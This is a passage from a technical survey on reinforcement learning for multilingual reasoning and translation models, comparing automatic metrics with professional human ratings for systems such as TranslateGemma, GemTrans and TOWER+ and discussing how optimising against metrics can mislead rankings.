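The most detailed comparison of training and test languages comes from reasoning tasks. In *GRPO Beyond English* (August 2026), researchers at Apple experimented with nine models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. They trained a separate copy of each model on puzzles in each of eleven languages (English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Telugu and Bengali), and another copy on all eleven. Each run used GRPO for 500 steps without a KL penalty.

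A program checked each answer, so errors in a reward model cannot explain any losses. Correct answers also earned smaller bonuses for the right format and for reasoning in a chosen language, which was English in the results below. The table shows the nine models' average gain, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training.

| Trained in | Tested in English | Chinese | Spanish | Telugu | Swahili |
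|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 20.5 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Chinese | 22.4 | 27.5 | 22.6 | 20.3 | 18.3 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 21.9 | 27.5 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 32.2 |

Gains were largest when the training and test languages matched, but every other combination improved too. On English tests, training in another language produced at least 79% of the gain from training in English, but on Swahili tests it produced at most 64% of the gain from training in Swahili. On kinds of puzzle absent from training, average scores also rose by 5.4 to 11.3 points in every combination, although training in the test language was not always best.

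Some models had severe losses that these averages don't show. One group of test puzzles, which the researchers deliberately kept out of training, contained a lot of English text, such as word problems. The next table shows how scores on these puzzles changed for Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reasoning and chat training.

| Trained in | Tested in English | Chinese | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
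| English | +2.2 | +3.1 | +4.0 | +6.8 |
| Russian | +5.5 | +6.8 | +6.7 | +9.9 |
| Telugu | −13.6 | −10.9 | −11.8 | +5.1 |
| Swahili | −19.2 | −14.8 | −14.3 | +6.6 |
| All eleven | +4.5 | +6.1 | +3.9 | +2.6 |

This is cross-direction harm in the strict sense, but between languages rather than translation directions. Training in Swahili alone improved Swahili and worsened English, Chinese and Spanish, while training in Russian for the same number of steps improved all four. The harm therefore depended on the training language. Training in Bengali also lowered the English score, by 5.4 points, but training in the other languages did not. Training on a mixture of all eleven languages prevented the loss, even though the mixture included Swahili and Telugu.

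The researchers trained each combination only once, so individual figures could change with another random seed. But they saw the same severe losses from Swahili and Telugu across the Qwen3 models that had already had reasoning and chat training, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

Losses were broader on difficult mathematics. Qwen3-4B's average score across all test languages fell by 4.2 points after training in English, 19.2 after Spanish, 25.5 after Swahili and 27.9 after Russian. Training on the mixture of eleven languages did not prevent the loss here, and the average fell by 22.4 points. The larger Qwen3-8B lost only 8.9 points with the same mixture.

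The starting model mattered as much as the language. Qwen3-4B-Base, the version without that earlier reasoning and chat training, gained about 14 points on the same mathematics when tested in its training language, rising from roughly 3% to 17.5%. Qwen3-4B fell from about 38% to 22.1%, but it remained the better model because it had started much higher. Its decline resembles that of a model already near its peak quality, although English training did far less damage than training in the other languages. The researchers note that a KL penalty might have limited the losses while also reducing the gains somewhat.

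### When the output language is part of the task

A puzzle usually has the same answer in any language. A model trained on Swahili puzzles can get better at Chinese ones by improving its reasoning in English, which is what these rewards encouraged. When prompted in a language not used in training, the models trained on a single language reasoned in English about 90% of the time. A translation model cannot rely on English in this way, because it has to write in the requested language.

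Another set of runs in *GRPO Beyond English* rewarded reasoning in the language of the prompt. When models trained on one language were given prompts in others, they reasoned in the training language 51% of the time and in the prompt's language only 35% of the time. This need not affect a puzzle's score if the final answer is correct, but in translation the same behavior would produce output in the wrong language.

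The language favoured by the reward also affected how much of their earlier ability the models lost. After training on Swahili puzzles, the smallest Gemma model got worse at easy mathematics if the reward favoured reasoning in Swahili, but improved if the reward favoured English. A larger Gemma model showed the same pattern with Bengali.

So far, the translation experiments do not show this habit spreading. BLEU rose in all 25 languages that Uhlig and colleagues left out of training, which would be unlikely if many outputs had switched to German or Russian. Feng and colleagues trained a model on English and Chinese to write out its reasoning before each translation. In their examples, the reasoning began in English and gradually moved to the target language, even when that was Japanese, which was not in the training data. The model had apparently learned to follow the requested language instead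 of always choosing Chinese. This may be easier to learn in translation than in chat, because every translation prompt includes the target language.

Transfer in translation also requires the model to know the target language already. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) tested GRPO on languages that were new to Qwen3-4B-Base, with character overlap (chrF) as the reward. When the prompt included dictionary entries, example translations and grammar passages, the reward reached 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 without the dictionary entries. With none of this help, it levelled off near 0.29 after about 50 steps, close to the untrained model's score. Reward training could not teach the model the words of a new language, though it could make a model such as Uhlig's more consistent in using the Latvian it already knew.

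## Human evaluation of released translation systems

Most of the losses described so far were measured with automatic scores, but professional translators have also rated some released systems. When Google released TranslateGemma in January 2026, it published such ratings for ten translation directions, one of which got clearly worse.

### TranslateGemma improves on average and loses from Japanese

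Google started from its general-purpose Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, it trained them with reinforcement learning on five rewards at once.

| Reward | What it scores |
|---|---|
| MetricX in QE mode | The whole translation |
| AutoMQM, a Gemma model trained on MQM annotations | Individual errors and their severity |
| chrF | Character overlap with a reference written by Gemini |
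| Naturalness judge | Passages that a native speaker would not write |
| General reward model | Reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability |

AutoMQM and the naturalness judge mark particular passages, so training can penalise the faulty tokens instead of the whole translation. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, Google added up the advantages from the different rewards and normalised them over the batch, whereas GRPO normalises within each group of candidates.

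On MetricX, the 27-billion-parameter model improved in all 55 language pairs tested, and its average error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09. But MetricX was also used to select the training translations and as a reward. All 55 pairs have English as the source language.

Professional translators marked errors under MQM in literary, news and social media texts. The same translator rated every system's version of a document, so a harsh rater could not put one system at a disadvantage. Lower scores are better, so a negative difference is an improvement.

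| Direction | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | Difference | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 | +0.1 | 3.2 |
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | −1.6 | 4.6 |
| English to Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | −0.7 | 4.6 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | −1.0 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | −1.0 | 8.5 |
| English to Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | −1.1 | 8.4 |
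| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | −1.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 | +0.1 | 11.4 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 | +1.8 | 15.7 |
| Mean | 6.43 | 5.85 | −0.58 | 7.94 |

The mean penalty of the 27B model fell by 9%, but results varied by language direction. Seven directions improved, including low-resource ones such as English to Marathi. The two directions into German stayed level, although English to German had improved on MetricX, from 1.63 to 1.19. Japanese to English worsened by 1.8 points, a larger change than any of the improvements. The published scores have no confidence intervals, so it is uncertain how much of each difference is due to chance.

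Google looked at the error categories and traced the Japanese loss to mistranslated named entities, such as the names of people and places, while other kinds of error became less common. The model's English may therefore have improved apart from the names, but news readers would probably not accept wrong names in exchange for better English elsewhere.

The amount of Japanese-to-English text in the training data might help explain the loss, but Google's charts of the training mixture label only some of the directions, and Japanese to English isn't one of them. The largest labelled share is for Japanese and Chinese, at 7.6% of the SFT mixture and 9.3% of the reinforcement learning mixture. A translator into Chinese can often keep the characters of a Japanese name, while a translator into English has to know how to read them. Heavy training between Japanese and Chinese could have taught the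 model habits that fail in English, which would be cross-direction harm, but this is conjecture. Japanese to English is also the only one of the ten directions with English as the target, so the problem could be with translation into English generally.

This comparison is limited mainly because nobody published human scores for the model after SFT and before reinforcement learning. The table compares the original Gemma 3 with the finished TranslateGemma, so either stage could have damaged the translation of names. Human ratings of a model trained with SFT alone, on the same Japanese documents, would show which stage did.

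### Separating reinforcement learning from fine-tuning

GemTrans, an earlier Google system entered at WMT 2025, provides part of the missing comparison. It used the same 27B Gemma 3 model and three of the five rewards: MetricX, AutoMQM and the general reward model. *Google Translate's Research Submission to WMT2025* (Finkelstein, Kovacs and colleagues, 2025) gives automatic scores for each stage, averaged over eleven translation directions out of English.

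| Stage | MetricX (lower is better) | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 3.08 | 82.7 | 41.3 |
| First attempt at SFT, on 17 language pairs | 2.94 | 82.8 | 37.7 |
| Final SFT | 2.86 | 84.4 | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, QE rewards | 2.40 | 83.7 | 37.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, reference-based MetricX | 2.85 | 83.7 | 40.4 |

SFT alone can severely harm some translation directions, so rewards should not be blamed for every loss. In the first attempt at SFT, languages in the training data improved, but others got much worse, especially those with alphabets that the data lacked. Bengali, which was absent from the data, fell from 41.83 to 13.87 on chrF. A gentler version of SFT can remove this harm. When the team lowered the learning rate, froze the token embeddings, and mixed in general instructions and MQM annotations, Bengali rose to 45.40, still without any Bengali translations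 in training. TranslateGemma's SFT also froze the embeddings and included general instructions, which makes a collapse on this scale unlikely but does not rule out a smaller loss in Japanese names.

Reinforcement learning on the QE rewards improved MetricX by 0.46 points but lowered COMET by 0.7 and chrF by 6.8. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* gives thresholds for 80% agreement, and both falls exceed them. Finkelstein and colleagues suspected that the model had overfitted to MetricX, and they used Gemini to compare it with the version trained on reference-based MetricX. The QE version did slightly better when Gemini compared the two translations side by side. The reference-based version did better when Gemini marked errors and gave a quality score, by 75.6 to 68.0.

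The QE version may have been more fluent but less accurate, which would explain the two verdicts. By Gemini's count, it had fewer fluency errors but considerably more accuracy errors. In one German translation, the model expanded UCL and LSE into the universities' full names. The team found many such additions helpful, but some were wrong or invented. They chose the more fluent version for the competition. TranslateGemma's later reward mixture includes chrF, which discourages additions that are not in the reference.

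Human raters at WMT 2025 scored both GemTrans and the unmodified Gemma 3 27B in five translation directions, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better. The organisers' report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), gives the results.

| Direction | Gemma 3 27B | GemTrans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Estonian | 45.9 | 51.7 | +5.8 |
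| Czech to Ukrainian | 88.6 | 90.2 | +1.6 |
| English to Russian | 61.7 | 62.5 | +0.8 |
| Czech to German | 82.0 | 82.6 | +0.6 |
| English to Czech | 75.6 | 73.2 | −2.4 |

Only the Estonian gain is large enough to separate the two systems in the official ranking. The loss in Czech could be due to chance, and a single annotator rated all the English-to-Czech output. Still, the human scores don't support the large lead over Gemma 3 that automatic metrics gave GemTrans in that direction. These figures again reflect the combined effect of both training stages.

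Alastruey and colleagues evaluated Meta's 8-billion-parameter Omnilingual MT model both after SFT and after reinforcement learning, a comparison that TranslateGemma lacks, though they used only automatic scores. They concluded that reinforcement learning degraded no evaluated direction. Half of the reward came from chrF++ and half from MetricX, and a KL penalty kept the model near the SFT checkpoint. Ordinary GRPO had worked poorly because the SFT model's candidates varied too little, so the team replaced it with DAPO, a variant whose sampling avoids groups with no learning signal, and drew 64 candidates per prompt.

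The next table shows xCOMET scores on a scale from 0 to 1. BOUQuET is a test set the team built for the project.

| Test | Into English, SFT | Into English, rewards | Out of English, SFT | Out of English, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOUQuET, sentences | 0.732 | 0.741 | 0.611 | 0.616 |
| BOUQuET, paragraphs | 0.549 | 0.555 | 0.404 | 0.403 |
| FLORES+ | 0.735 | 0.747 | 0.539 | 0.541 |
| FLORES+, 20 difficult languages | 0.382 | 0.393 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
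| Bible | 0.685 | 0.689 | 0.656 | 0.661 |

Each score is an average over a group of directions. The score for paragraphs translated out of English fell from 0.404 to 0.403. A change that small means nothing by itself, but it could hide larger losses in individual directions. In an average over 200 languages, a loss of 0.1 in one language would lower the result by only 0.0005. The scores therefore support the claim that no group of directions got noticeably worse, but not the stronger claim that "no evaluated direction" did.

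Averaged over the five tests, xCOMET scores rose more for translation into English (0.008) than out of it (0.002). Even these small gains may be partly metric interference, because xCOMET resembles MetricX, which was part of the reward. The chrF++ half of the reward and the KL penalty may have kept the model from drifting as far as GemTrans did, but the experiment did not test them separately.

### Where people overturned the automatic ranking

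WMT 2025 evaluated 60 systems. For most directions, the organisers first ranked them by AutoRank, an average of five automatic metrics. They then had people rate about 18 systems per direction. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by the metrics in every human-evaluated direction except English to Bhojpuri, but human raters placed it much lower in several languages. The ranks below include the human reference translations, and the last column gives the correlation between annotators who rated the same texts.

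| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine system | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 | 0.53 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 | 0.28 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 | 0.51 |

The evidence is strongest for Arabic and Icelandic, where the gaps are large and the annotators mostly agreed. In Japanese, the annotators agreed little about individual texts, so the exact rank is less reliable. In Italian, the system ranked first by automatic evaluation shared first place in the human evaluation. The same happened in English to Korean, which people rated under MQM.

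Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may come from the system's training. Its developers used GRPO with rewards from xCOMET and GEMBA, a set of instructions for using a language model to judge translations. AutoRank includes a smaller xCOMET model and two GEMBA judges, so the system was trained on metrics closely related to those used to rank it. This is metric interference, and the size of the resulting error differed between languages. This difference does not show that GRPO made the system worse in Icelandic or Arabic, because people did not rate an earlier version.

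Arabic failed for a more specific reason: Egyptian Arabic was confused with Modern Standard Arabic. GemTrans scored 3.7 for the same mistake, which barely affected its metric scores. Copying the source would have been easier to detect. In a test by the organisers, COMETKiwi gave an average of 0.23 to English source texts presented as their own translations, compared with 0.55 for the references.

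Two versions of CommandA show how an average can hide this kind of failure. CommandA is a general-purpose model, and CommandA-WMT is a variant entered in the competition. Human raters scored the variant higher in English to Czech (82.6 against 76.4), English to Italian (75.5 against 73.2) and English to Ukrainian (86.3 against 84.0). In Egyptian Arabic, the variant scored 34.6 and the general model scored 74.0, yet AutoRank placed the variant ahead there too. The ratings are not enough to determine which part of the adaptation caused the loss, or whether rewards contributed.

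For Bhojpuri, the organisers considered the learned metrics too unreliable and ranked systems only by chrF++, a simple score. Shy-hunyuan-MT failed on both chrF++ and the human evaluation, where it scored 1.7 out of 100. GemTrans scored too low on chrF++ to reach the human evaluation, and Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that it wrote Hindi instead.

TranslateGemma shows a similar reversal between model sizes. On MetricX, the 12B TranslateGemma beat the unmodified 27B Gemma 3 in all seven directions out of English that also have human ratings. Translators preferred the 12B model in only two of them, Italian and Marathi. They rated the two models equal in Swahili and the 12B model worse in German, Korean, Chinese and Serbian. The two evaluations used different texts, which could account for some of the disagreement, but probably not for Serbian. In Serbian, MetricX gave the 12B model an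 error score of 2.68, slightly better than the 27B model's 2.78, but translators gave it a penalty of 15.8, almost twice the larger model's 8.7.

The alphabet may be the cause. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and the human evaluation required Cyrillic. At WMT 2025, the original Gemma 3 12B wrote 22.4% of the words in its Cyrillic translations in Latin letters, compared with 2.2% for the 27B model. If the smaller TranslateGemma inherited this fault and MetricX did not detect it, people would have penalised an error that did not lower the reward.

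A researcher with translation experience checked some of the human WMT annotations for Serbian and found that annotators had missed obviously incorrect words and marked correct passages as errors. Some had marked every word of a text as wrong because it was in Latin letters, and had given such texts scores ranging from 10 to 90. The researcher then re-rated nine versions of 40 documents, counting especially idiomatic passages as well as errors. GemTrans had the largest share of idiomatic words (5.67%), ahead of the human translation, but errors covered a relatively high 9.6% of its words. As in German, the model appears to have gained fluency and lost accuracy.

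Raters normally disagree about how good a translation is. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between English and Chinese from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.57 points. A single rating is therefore weak evidence, and a human evaluation that compares two versions of a model needs many documents and the same raters for both versions.

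*Hy-MT3* cites WMT 2026 results on how well automatic scores matched human ratings in eight translation directions. For individual passages, the correlation was 0.736 for Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge, 0.601 for chrF, 0.540 for xCOMET and 0.426 for COMETKiwi. The order was the same when the scores were used to rank whole systems. xCOMET and COMETKiwi, two of the most common rewards, thus matched human ratings less closely than chrF, which measures character overlap. On these figures, an LLM judge is the more accurate reward, but a translation model trained against one could still learn the judge's errors.

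### Human preferences as training data

Developers can also put human judgments into training directly. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *TOWER+*, with models of 2, 9 and 72 billion parameters from the translation company Unbabel. Professional linguists had corrected the output of an earlier Tower model, and the researchers paired each correction with the uncorrected version, treating the correction as the preferred translation. They also used choices that linguists had made between alternative translations during earlier quality checks.

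The team used metrics to select the remaining translation pairs. The model produced 24 candidates per source text, and the pair consisted of those with the highest and lowest COMET scores. To limit the bias of a single metric, the team kept a pair only if MetricX and a Llama model ranked the two translations in the same order. This filter removes errors peculiar to COMET but not those that all three share.

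The training used a relative of DPO called weighted preference optimisation, because DPO had improved translation little or not at all over SFT. In a stage-by-stage comparison on Gemma 2 9B, weighted preference optimisation substantially improved xCOMET scores. A final round of GRPO did not measurably change translation quality on average. Its rewards came mostly from checks on whether the model followed instructions, such as converting dates to a requested format, and from judging which of two translations was better. None of the rewards scored the model's own translations.

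Preferences between translations of the same sentence are less affected by reviewers' strictness than isolated ratings are. If reviewers in one country are stricter, they mark down both translations and the preference stays the same. But a model trained on isolated ratings, such as a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, could learn to associate strict users' language with low scores. A chatbot reportedly stopped using Croatian for this reason, though the story is unverified.

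Rei and colleagues report automatic scores averaged over groups of 7, 15 and 24 target languages, which could hide a loss in a single translation direction. The 72B version's average xCOMET score was higher than the previous Tower model's for the seven high-resource languages (86.68 against 86.40) but lower for the group of 15 (83.29 against 83.88). The team attributes the lower score to the new base model, Qwen 2.5, which is weaker than the Gemma 2 family in many languages, and not to the larger number of languages the new version covers.

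Human ratings from WMT 2025 fit that explanation. In English to Icelandic translation, the 9B Tower model scored 57.4 and the 72B model scored 46.3, although both had the same kind of preference training. The organisers did not use the prompts the models were trained with, which may have lowered both scores. The 11-point gap suggests that the languages a model knows before reward training can matter more than its size.
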